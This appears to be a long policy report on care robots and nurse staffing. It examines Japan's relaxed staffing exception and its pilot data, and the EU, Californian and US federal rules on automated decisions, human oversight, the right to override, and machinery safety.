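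The researchers searched publications and patents for robots that could do a nurse's tasks and found 26 functions, from carrying medicines to drawing blood. They then took timings of nurses' work with 7,073 patients on 72 wards in six hospitals. A patient received an average of 2.32 hours of direct nursing a day, of which 1.44 hours (62 per cent) went on tasks that matched one of the 26 functions.

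This estimate assumes that a robot that can do any part of a task can do all of it without help. If robots saved half the time on each task, the figure would be 31 per cent, before subtracting any time staff spent looking after the robots. Only 15.6 per cent of the robots were in use, while 71.9 per cent were still designs. The timings date from 2016.

The list of 26 tasks is also surprising. Ward rounds took the most time, at 0.53 hours a patient, followed by psychological and social support. A robot can travel round a ward with a camera, but a nurse on her rounds notices when a patient has gone quiet. Comforting people is also one of the things the nurses interviewed in Singapore most wanted to keep doing. The calculation is useful for showing where nurses' time goes, but almost worthless for forecasting how many nurses a hospital could do without.

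### Nine workers instead of ten

Japan lets some care homes employ fewer people if they use technology. The ordinary rule, set out in the health ministry's *特定施設入居者生活介護・地域密着型特定施設入居者生活介護* (2026), requires at least one full-time-equivalent nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. Since 2024, fee-charging homes and similar residences licensed to provide care have been able to apply for an exception that lowers the minimum to 0.9 for every three. A home with 30 such residents then needs nine full-time-equivalent staff instead of ten.

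A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them, so ten full-time posts provide an average of 2.4 workers at any moment, and nine provide 2.1, ignoring holidays and sick leave. Losing one post means losing five eight-hour shifts a week. The home can take these shifts from the afternoons or from the nights, when the ordinary rule already allows a single worker on duty.

The conditions are in the health ministry's *「指定居宅サービス等の事業の人員、設備及び運営に関する基準」等における生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について* (2024). The home must install sensors in every room that alert staff when a resident leaves the bed or is about to. All care workers on duty must have headsets or a similar way of talking to each other, and the home must keep its care records on software. A home can therefore qualify without owning a robot in the ordinary sense of a machine that moves.

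It must also divide the work differently, for example by having assistants clear tables and make beds. A committee that includes people who do the caring has to oversee a trial of at least three months. During the trial the home keeps its normal number of staff, but some of them wait in the building without working, so the rest can show whether they manage without them. The home then compares the results with those from before the trial, and has to show that

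- the share of care workers' time that goes on direct care has risen, according to a five-day study of how they spend it
- residents' wellbeing and their everyday and cognitive functioning are no worse
- care workers' average monthly hours, including overtime, have fallen
- care workers' stress is no worse, with a separate check on their motivation after the trial.

If the home passes, it may reduce staffing only to the level it tried out. The committee must keep meeting at least every three months, and the home must repeat the measurements every year. It also needs on-call staff who should be able to arrive within about half an hour in an emergency.

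These are serious conditions, and the worker's say on the committee has some value. But a care home could pass the first test by having fewer staff give the same amount of direct care. Suppose ten workers together give 2,200 minutes of direct care a day, or 220 minutes each. If nine workers give the same total, each gives about 244 minutes, so the share of their time spent on direct care goes up even though residents get no more of it. The tests on hours and stress guard against the worst version of this, in which the nine work harder and longer.

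The trial also can't fully reproduce conditions after approval. While colleagues wait downstairs, everyone knows that help is a minute away if two residents fall at once. After approval, those colleagues may be half an hour away. None of the four tests counts falls, although the committee must examine accidents and near misses that the equipment causes.

Residents or their families must agree to the bedroom sensors and may have them switched off. This is a proper safeguard, but once a home has cut a staff post because it has sensors, each refusal is harder for the home to accommodate, and staff have a stronger reason to persuade the resident to accept them. The committee is supposed to consider regular rounds for residents who need particular caution, so the home should keep enough staff to make them.

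### What the pilots found

The health ministry followed ten homes that tried this way of working in the 2024 financial year, and its *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025) presents the results as encouraging. In three homes that had started a year earlier, care workers spent 232.3 minutes of every 480 on direct care, up from 209.3. In six newer ones, the figure rose from 233.8 to 251.1. The share of staff with low stress scores across the newer pilots rose from 49 to 56 per cent. Night staff who had patrolled between floors could do so less often, and used the time saved to write up records and plan shifts.

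Staff in the three older homes also thought their residents were livelier. The share of residents whose facial expressions they rated as increased rose from 16 to 61 per cent. These ratings may have been biased, because the staff had spent a year making the new system work. None of the pilots had a comparison group of homes that changed nothing.

The larger problem is that the minutes are per worker, and most of the homes had fewer workers per resident by the end. Dividing each worker's minutes of direct care by the number of residents per worker gives a rough estimate of the care each resident received. The staffing figures in the table are simple averages across the homes in each group.

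| Homes | Direct care per worker, minutes in 480 | Residents per staff member | Direct care per resident, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in their second year | 209.3, then 232.3 | 2.80, then 2.98 | 75, then 78 |
| Six in their first year | 233.8, then 251.1 | 2.66, then 2.91 | 88, then 86 |
| One special nursing home | 257.7, then 277.3 | 2.7, then 3.0 | 95, then 92 |

The last column is approximate because the staffing figures include nurses while the minutes cover care workers, and because the two sets of starting figures for the three older homes come from different dates. Direct care rose by 7 to 11 per cent per worker, but the change per resident was somewhere between a gain of 4 per cent and a loss of 3 per cent. The homes seem to have given residents about the same amount of direct care with fewer staff, rather than the extra attention that the first column suggests. That is still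 a real achievement when 570,000 more workers are needed.

In the later measurements, the ministry also did not count the work assistants did apart from direct care. If a care worker used to wash dishes and an assistant now washes them, the care worker's share of direct care rises, as intended, but the home still has to pay for the time spent washing dishes.

None of the pilot homes cut staffing as far as the exception allows, which is 3.33 residents per staff member. The home with the fewest staff per resident reached 3.14, and another ended up with slightly more staff per resident than it had started with. The special nursing home lost staff to resignations, sick leave and influenza during the pilot, and its managers credited the headsets and sensors with keeping overtime from rising much. In a home like this, technology helps the remaining staff manage a temporary shortage.

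### Where the slack went

A less welcome result of the pilot was that slack time in the three older homes fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes in every 480. Slack time is working time when a care worker is free to respond to something unexpected. The ministry records breaks separately.

Direct care rose by 23.0 minutes per worker and slack fell by 13.7 minutes, so more than half of the added care time could have come from slack, though the figures don't show whether it did. Some of that slack may well have been wasted time, but a care home needs some slack so that staff can respond when a resident unexpectedly falls, vomits or panics.

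A simple calculation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose four care workers are on the floor and each is free for 36.6 minutes in 480, or 7.6 per cent of the time. If their free moments come at random, the chance that at least one of them is free when something happens is

1 − (1 − 0.076)⁴ = 27 per cent.

With 22.9 minutes each, the chance of finding a worker free falls to 18 per cent, or to 14 per cent if the home also has only three workers on the floor. When no one is free, someone has to leave another resident, perhaps half-dressed or halfway through a meal. The real chance in the morning rush is probably lower still, because free moments bunch together at quiet times.

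Slack time also gives staff the chance to check a robot's proposals properly, and gives a care assistant the chance to mention to the nurse that the man in room 9 has been dizzy. An employer who removes this time may not notice any loss for weeks, because the routine work still gets done.

Homes that apply for the exception have to record slack in the same five-day study as direct care, but slack isn't one of the tests for granting it. The ministry could easily make it one, for instance by refusing the exception to a home whose slack has fallen below a set number of minutes, or by requiring the home to report the share of urgent calls that somebody answered within five minutes. The second would be better because an employer can't meet it by recording idle minutes that staff didn't have.

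### How many homes use it, and the target for 2040

Very few homes have used the exception. At the end of November 2025, nine homes belonging to three organisations were using it. Press reports in 2026 gave the number as 27. If that figure came from the survey in the health ministry's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), which ran from September to November 2025, both counts are from the same autumn and don't show that use has tripled.

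The paperwork must deter some homes, but most also have little to gain from the exception. Japanese homes generally employ more people than the law requires. Eligible homes averaged 2.6 residents per staff member in 2023, so a typical one could already cut staff a good deal without permission. Alternatively, a home that installs the same three kinds of equipment and shows similar improvements can claim an extra payment and keep all its staff.

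The government's ambitions extend well beyond nine homes. Its care targets for "flexible staffing" are 1.3 per cent in 2026, 8.1 per cent in 2029 and 33.2 per cent by 2040. The official table defines these figures as the rate of change in staffing levels since 2023 across special nursing homes, rehabilitation homes and the licensed homes that the exception covers. They are not the share of homes that will have relaxed staffing, and press accounts have differed from the table.

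It does not spell out what exactly is to change by a third. The likeliest meaning is a third more residents per worker. That would fit another of the ministry's targets, a 25 per cent cut in total working time at homes that use the exception or claim the higher technology payment, because three workers doing the work of four have a third more residents each. If every type of home changed equally, the averages would move like this:

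| Type of home | Residents per staff member, 2023 | With 33.2 per cent more |
|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Rehabilitation homes | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Licensed homes that can use the exception | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The last figure exceeds even the 3.33 allowed under the exception. Either special nursing homes will have to change more than the others, or the government will have to loosen the legal minimum again. Either way, the government would be relying on far bigger savings than any pilot home achieved.

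### The dispute over staffing money

The case for looser staffing rules starts from the posts that care homes can't fill. A staffing ratio counts workers without measuring the care residents receive. If nine workers with sensors and headsets can look after 30 residents as well as ten did without them, a rule that requires a tenth may force a home to leave beds empty when it can't hire one. Families on the waiting list then have to provide the care themselves, and anyone who defends the ratio has to take that into account.

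Japan's finance ministry adds the argument about cost. *財政制度等審議会の建議の方向* (2026), a paper that finance minister Satsuki Katayama submitted in June, called for health and social care to maintain the quality of services with less labour. *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議* (2026), an article in the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞, describes the more detailed proposals that the ministry's advisory council made in November. The council wants the government to reduce the extra payments that homes receive for having more staff, which are separate from the legal minimum, and to relax the conditions for claiming them. In the longer run, it wants the government to pay providers for results, such as higher productivity and wages, or residents who need less care than before.

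The council also conceded that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or pay. It blamed the payment system, because a home that buys technology and then cuts staff can lose its extra payments. The home therefore keeps its staff, and the savings do not appear.

That explanation is reasonable, but a simpler one is that the technology doesn't save much labour. Either would explain the absence of a link. If the government cuts the payments, homes will shed posts they no longer need if the council is right. But if the technology doesn't save much labour, the cut will make homes shed posts they still need, and the remaining staff will have to do the extra work.

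Care workers have good reason to worry about robots taking their place, even where nobody loses a job. A nursing assistant in Chengdu was sure that a robot would mean more residents for him to look after, and the Japanese government now has roughly that as a target. Unless a contract or law requires otherwise, the manager who writes the rota decides how to use the time a robot saves. The manager can let staff sit with a dying resident or remove a shift.

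Part of the disagreement is over what "productivity" means. The health ministry's *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026) defines productivity in care as better ways of working that lighten the load on staff and make time for direct care. The finance ministry uses the word to mean providing the same service with fewer hours of work. A home that uses its saved time for longer baths has become more productive by the first definition but not by the second. Finding no link between technology and productivity is therefore a bad result for only some of the people who use the term.

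Better evidence could settle some of this. Homes that use the exception already have to report on wellbeing, working hours and stress each year. The health ministry could publish those results alongside data on falls, slack time and staff turnover, and compare them with results from similar homes that bought the same equipment but kept their staff. It would soon learn more from this than from ten pilots without a comparison group. Until then, it seems wiser to let homes apply one at a time than to cut the staffing payments for all of them.

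### Hotels and restaurants

Hotels and restaurants have no comparable minimum number of staff per guest. A restaurant owner who buys a delivery robot can cut a shift the next day without running a trial, consulting a committee or surveying staff about stress. Suppose the robot saves each of four waiters 15 minutes an hour. The total equals one waiter's time, so the owner may send one home. But the savings come in scattered minutes, so the remaining three have no slack when a large party arrives or somebody drops a tray. The owner could also keep all four and hope that diners notice the better service. The choice depends on wages, competition and how hard it is to hire.

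The best-known attempt to run a hotel largely with robots went badly. The Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki prefecture opened in 2015 with robots at reception, including talking dinosaurs. In January 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had got rid of more than half of its 243 robots because many of them annoyed guests or made work for the staff. The doll in one man's room mistook his snoring for a question and kept waking him to ask him to repeat it. The robots that carried luggage could reach only about two dozen rooms. Human staff had to copy guests' passports because the dinosaurs at reception couldn't.

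Robots have improved since then, and one hotel that bought novelties partly for publicity is weak evidence about machines that bring towels to a door. But the case does show how quickly a hotel can discover that it has replaced the wrong work. Guests complained, wrote reviews and could stay somewhere else the next night, so the owner had strong reason to bring human staff back.

A care home gets much weaker signals from its residents than a restaurant gets from its customers. A resident with dementia may be unable to explain that nobody came when she called. Her family may have waited months for the place, and moving her could do more harm than leaving her there. This is a good reason for the law to set a minimum in care homes while letting customers judge restaurants, and for regulators to ask for strong evidence before lowering that minimum.

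## What the law counts as assisting and what as deciding

Staffing rules such as Japan's set how many people are on duty, but not who makes the decisions during a shift. Other laws govern who decides, and many of them depend on whether a machine assists a person or decides in the person's place. Lawmakers have defined that distinction in several ways.

Suppose a care home has a robot that patrols the corridors at night, collects readings from the bed sensors and ranks residents by how soon each needs a visit. The ranking appears on the care workers' handsets. The supplier calls the system assistive, and the workers are free to visit residents in any order, but they follow the ranking 98 per cent of the time.

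### When a score becomes a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

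Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having somebody tap "yes" before anything happens.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned someone whom a lender turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If the score hadn't counted as a decision, the borrower would have had a gap in legal protection, because the agency could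 deny having decided anything and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

The care home's ranking looks much like the credit score, and staff who follow it 98 per cent of the time surely draw strongly on it. The home could still have two defences. First, SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a resident can complain to the home about both the ranking and the visits. Second, the ranking has to affect residents significantly. Waiting ten minutes longer for a blanket is not a significant effect, but going unvisited all night probably is, and the 2018 guidelines give effects on access to health services as an example. A court would therefore probably treat the ranking as a decision if residents near the bottom of the list regularly missed checks, but not if everyone had a visit within the hour.

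Because the ranking uses health data, Article 22 would allow it as an automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Some residents with dementia can't give that consent, so the home's best remedy would be to give staff a real part in the decision.

The wording of Article 22 may change. One of the two proposals in the European Commission's November 2025 package would make it easier to justify an automated decision by pointing to a contract, but would keep the word "solely". Legislators gave priority to the other proposal, which is on AI, according to the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

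### What a reviewer must know and do in California

California's privacy agency has a more detailed test. Its rules, which businesses already using automated decision technology must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business avoids the second description only if a human reviewer

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
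- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under this test, the 98 per cent matters less than what staff do before they agree. A worker makes the decision herself if she reads the evening's notes and thinks about who seemed unwell at supper before agreeing with the ranking, even if she agrees every night, but not if she simply goes to whoever is top of the list. The rules set no minimum time for a review, but a home that allowed five seconds for each one would struggle to show that its staff had done any analysis.

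The rules may not apply to the home. They cover only significant decisions, such as providing or denying healthcare services, and the home could argue that putting a resident fifth on a list does not deny her care. California's privacy law also covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, and excludes most records that medical privacy laws already protect. A large for-profit chain of assisted-living homes is therefore more likely to fall under the rules than a charity's nursing home with the same robot.

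### Which care robots the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act has the most explicit duties on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

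Care technology is scattered across the categories, and some of it is in none of them.

| System | Treatment in EU law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that counts as machinery, such as a delivery robot | Machinery Regulation; the AI Act's oversight duties don't apply directly | 20 January 2027 |
| AI medical device that needs an outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for care | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
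| Software that triages emergency patients | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that allocates work according to staff members' behaviour or traits | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Companion robot that only converses | Usually not high-risk, but people must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |

The first row results from a late change. Machinery used to be on the list of products that the Act's high-risk rules cover in full. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators moved it to a second list because applying the Act and the Machinery Regulation together might create overlaps. For products on the second list, the Commission has to write the AI requirements into the product law instead. It has not yet done so for machinery, according to EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, though the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements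 apply in full. As things stand, a bed sensor that counts as a medical device may end up with stricter oversight duties than a 133-kilogram corridor robot.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product can be high-risk. AI now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The regulation's preamble excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. A supplier who advertises a ranking as a way to prevent falls is therefore describing something closer to a safety function than one who advertises the same ranking as a way to save staff some walking. A supplier's claim that its AI "only assists" may now have legal value.

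A system in one of the listed fields can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing a human assessment
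- do preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that files or translates residents' records before a nurse assesses them is a fair example of preparatory work. A ranking that staff nearly always follow is not preparatory, because it materially influences who gets a visit. The ranking would also fail because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their health.

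The care home's supplier may not need the exemption, because the Act's list does not clearly cover deciding the order of routine visits inside a home. A lawyer could argue that the ranking triages emergency patients on a night when two residents fall, but the supplier would reply that it was built for ordinary checks. The ranking software will be high-risk from August 2028 if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, for example because it predicts illness. Otherwise, it probably won't be high-risk.

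### What overseers must be able to do

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when something is going wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
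- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Awareness of overreliance is a weak protection, since errors planted in a chatbot's answers misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had trained to question them. The last item is more practical because it rules out a stop button that leaves someone hanging in a sling.

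Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, such as the care home. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. The article doesn't require their agreement, though national law may give them a right to consultation. When the organisation uses a system from the listed fields for decisions about people, it must inform those people too, whether the system makes the decisions or only helps to make them.

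The two articles fairly clearly cover three of the five conditions for real control over the final decision: information, competence and the power to change the outcome. They cover time only if a regulator reads it into "support", and they don't cover safety from punishment. A home could comply with both articles, train its night nurse well and give her an override button, but still mark her down every time she used it.

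Most care robots will not be high-risk, and the Act's main remaining duty for their operators is modest. Article 4 used to require every organisation that uses AI to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendments, organisations only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A leaflet in the staff room might be enough.

### Decisions that only a person may make

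Lawmakers can avoid arguments over how much a person contributed to a decision by requiring that a person make it. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who gets work through an app. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That fills one of the gaps in the AI Act. The directive covers a home carer who takes visits through an app but not a nurse employed by an ordinary care home, although the nurse is more likely to work beside a robot.

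In the United States, most rules of this kind protect the judgement of licensed professionals. The main new one is California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026) requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI system informs their care. It also bars facilities from using AI to perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

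The first part fits the care home well. The act covers systems whose recommendations aid clinical decisions about the "timing of care", and a list of who needs a visit soonest is close to a textbook example. But the home only has to preserve the nurse's ability to judge, whether or not she uses it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators dropped a requirement to take reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the system's output. Under that draft, inspectors could have asked how the nurse reached last night's decisions. Under the act, they can ask only whether she was able to disagree. A nurse with 30 seconds for each resident arguably isn't, so the act may still be useful to her.

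The act doesn't protect care assistants' judgement, because their certificates come under a different part of California law from nurses' licences. The robot may direct an assistant to make a visit that involves only looking in and offering a drink, since the law doesn't reserve that work for licence holders. But neither the robot nor an assistant following its instructions may take the nurse's place in assessing a resident who has just fallen. Assisted-living homes are mostly outside the act, because California licenses them separately from health facilities.

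Neither the nurses' union nor a spokesman for the sponsor of AB 1979 could give an example of AI in current use that the law would ban, according to the Mercury News reporting in World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. The most likely test of the law is a dispute at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. In July 2026, a union complained that an algorithm there, with no licensed clinician overseeing it, was recommending levels of care to people who sought mental health treatment. Kaiser's spokeswoman did not respond to a request for comment on the complaint, but said in a general statement that clinicians make the care decisions and AI tools only support them. A licensing board may now have to find out whether that is true. Suppliers give the same assurance about care robots.

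Other states have tried narrower rules. Several bar health insurers from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, and Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). The psychotherapy rule might cover a companion robot marketed as a treatment for depression. Delaware's House passed a bill that would bar AI from holding a nurse's or doctor's licence or using those titles, and by January 2026 the bill was before a Senate committee, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026). The bill would prevent a supplier from calling the patrol robot a nurse, but it would not affect how closely staff follow the robot's list.

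### Protection for people who overrule the machine

Suppose the care home's software also scores the workers and gives the lowest score to the one who departs from the ranking most often. Her manager wants to dismiss her.

California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight of nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027 and requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. It also bars employers from using automated systems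 to break labour, safety or civil rights laws, to infer a worker's protected status, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and act against those workers. A robot can therefore still tell workers which rooms to visit without human review, as long as the employer doesn't breach one of those bans.

SB 947 defines an automated decision system broadly, as one that helps "assist or replace" human judgement, and distinguishes assisting from deciding only later, in the employer's duties. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies on it primarily must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, and must notify the employee in writing. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,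 the employer can't use it. The act doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) expects the courts to test what it means. The act puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that a system played a part, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

The manager can meet the corroboration requirement by confirming from the log that the care worker ignored the ranking forty times last month, and then dismiss her. She could argue that the score was misleading because it left out her reasons, and she might win, but the act doesn't protect her simply for having used her judgement.

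Another California bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers "based solely on" their overriding a clinical decision system or following one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill's author, quoted by National Nurses United (2026), said most Californians want their nurse rather than a robot to make the final call. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, arguing in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that hospitals could not have acted against a worker even when a patient came to harm. Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed the other two. He considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

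His first objection has some merit. An employer who wants to punish an override can usually find a second reason, such as lateness, so that the punishment is no longer based solely on the override. The word "solely" is as easy to get around here as it is in European privacy law. But the veto has an odd result, because a nurse in California must keep the ability to disagree with AI but has no specific protection if she does.

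The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the fullest protection of these measures. Employers would have to let health professionals override an AI system's output in good time whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient, and train them in when and how to do it. A committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers would review the policy every quarter. The bill bans punishment for a proper override, including dismissal, a worse work schedule or a bad performance review. It also restricts the sharing of data on how often a particular person overrides the system, so the manager who received a weekly count of one nurse's rejected medicine cups would probably not have been allowed to see it. The bill covers certified workers too, so many nursing assistants would benefit.

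The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 9 October 2025, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, has published his own draft bill on health AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), the draft mainly covers which agency reviews AI products and how the government pays for them.

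Even the Right to Override Act deals with advice. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output, where output means a recommendation, decision or similar result. A nurse who visits room 12 before room 4 when the system ranked room 4 first has plainly overridden it. It is less clear whether a nurse overrides an output when she hits the emergency stop on a lifting robot because the man in it looks terrified.

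### What safety law requires of a robot that moves

Safety law covers the lifting robot much better. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. It generally requires an emergency stop that works without creating further risks. A machine that learns or adapts may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, it must also communicate what it is about to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand.

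The regulation comes close to requiring a human on the loop. Mobile machines that work without constant human control must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. This should apply to many delivery and patrol robots. It does not guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention or is free from other duties, such as washing someone.

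Technical standards fill in the details. Following them is voluntary, but following one that the EU has formally recognised creates a presumption that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The main standard for care robots has been ISO 13482, from 2014, which covers robots that fetch things, support people's movements or carry them, but excludes robots that are medical devices. The revision widens it to service robots in general. The 2014 version treats a robot's wrong decision as a hazard, like a sharp edge or a faulty battery, and requires the designer to ensure it doesn't create an unacceptable risk of harm. This requirement addresses whether the decision is dangerous and has little to do with who was entitled to make it. IEC 63310, from 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that help people live independently in connected homes, so it addresses how well a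 robot works rather than who makes the decision.

These requirements would help keep the patrol robot from running into anyone on its rounds, but they don't cover the order in which residents get their visits. The robot may meet every requirement for its movement even if it passes the door of a woman who needs help.

### What 98 per cent agreement can show

A regulator or court examining the care home would probably start with the 98 per cent agreement rate, since it is the only figure the home has. That rate alone can't show whether staff are deciding. They may agree because they check the ranking and find it nearly always right, or because they never check it.

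The figure becomes more useful if the home also knows how often the ranking is wrong. Let p be the share of rankings that are wrong and d the share from which staff depart. Even if every departure corrects a mistake, the share of mistakes that staff follow is at least

p − d

whenever p is larger than d. Out of 1,000 rankings, staff depart from 20. If 10 rankings were wrong, they could have caught every one. If 50 were wrong, they followed at least 30 bad rankings, and more if some of their departures were themselves mistakes. People who follow a machine more often than it is right must be following some of its errors.

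The home knows d from its own records, but probably not p. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but this ranking may not count as high-risk, and the supplier may have measured accuracy in a quieter building with healthier residents. To measure p, the home could have a worker visit a random sample of residents each night, regardless of their place on the list, and record who needed help. That would mean keeping some of the rounds that the robot was supposed to replace.

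## Workplace rules that give staff a real last word

A care home can comply with nearly all of these laws and still leave its night worker little choice but to follow the robot's ranking. Employers, unions and works councils can set more precise rules than legislators because they know the building, the rota and the robot. Many have agreed in writing that people decide. Such an agreement helps a worker only if she can show that her employer broke it, and much of the current wording makes this hard.

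### What nurses' contracts promise

The contract between the University of California (2026) and its nurses' union runs until January 2030. Under it, technology "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment" and may not replace the nurse's role in delivering care.

In New York, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike in January 2026, partly over AI. The contracts that followed gave over 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals their first AI safeguards, according to the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). Gothamist reported that Montefiore lets staff use their clinical judgement to override AI decisions about patient care, while Mount Sinai agreed to notify the union before rolling out technology that affects nurses' practice. At NewYork-Presbyterian, nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation may follow their own judgement. But if AI directly reduces the number of employees there,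 the two sides need only "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this. Schreiber (2026) is right that this wording protects no jobs, though *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* appeared on a socialist website that opposed the deal.

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed in August 2025 that AI would complement professional judgement "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Their *AI and Technology* (2025) doesn't specify who decides when intervening is appropriate. Some employers concede much less. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns in a committee.

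Montefiore's contract was in dispute within months. After the strike, 12 nurses who made the case to insurers for patients' treatment had to start using a program from Datavant. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), they thought it was meant to clear the strike backlog, but they had to keep using it after caseloads returned to normal. On 28 May, the hospital wrote to all 12 that it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a nurse on the union's executive committee said the layoffs violated the new contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. One nurse said management had told them it was not AI, although Datavant's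 website calls it an AI platform.

Whichever side is correct, a right to override AI in patient care does little to help nurses if their employer can argue that the program isn't AI or that the work isn't patient care, and it doesn't help a nurse who no longer has the job.

### A decision table for the night robot

An employer can avoid disputes over labels by listing the decisions reserved for staff instead of the technologies covered. A rule that no machine may decide whether to lift a resident or skip a night check applies whatever the supplier calls the software. For the hypothetical home with bed sensors and a mobile robot, the list could look like this.

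| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route along the corridor | Robot | Robot | Anyone nearby | Maker for the design, home for upkeep |
| Leaving the linen to go to room 12 | Bed sensor | Robot, under a rule the nurse approved | Care worker | Home |
| Entering the bedroom | Robot | Resident, beforehand or at the door | Resident or care worker | Home |
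| Lifting or holding her | Care worker | Resident, with the care worker's help | Resident or care worker | Care worker for her judgement, home for staffing, maker for faults |
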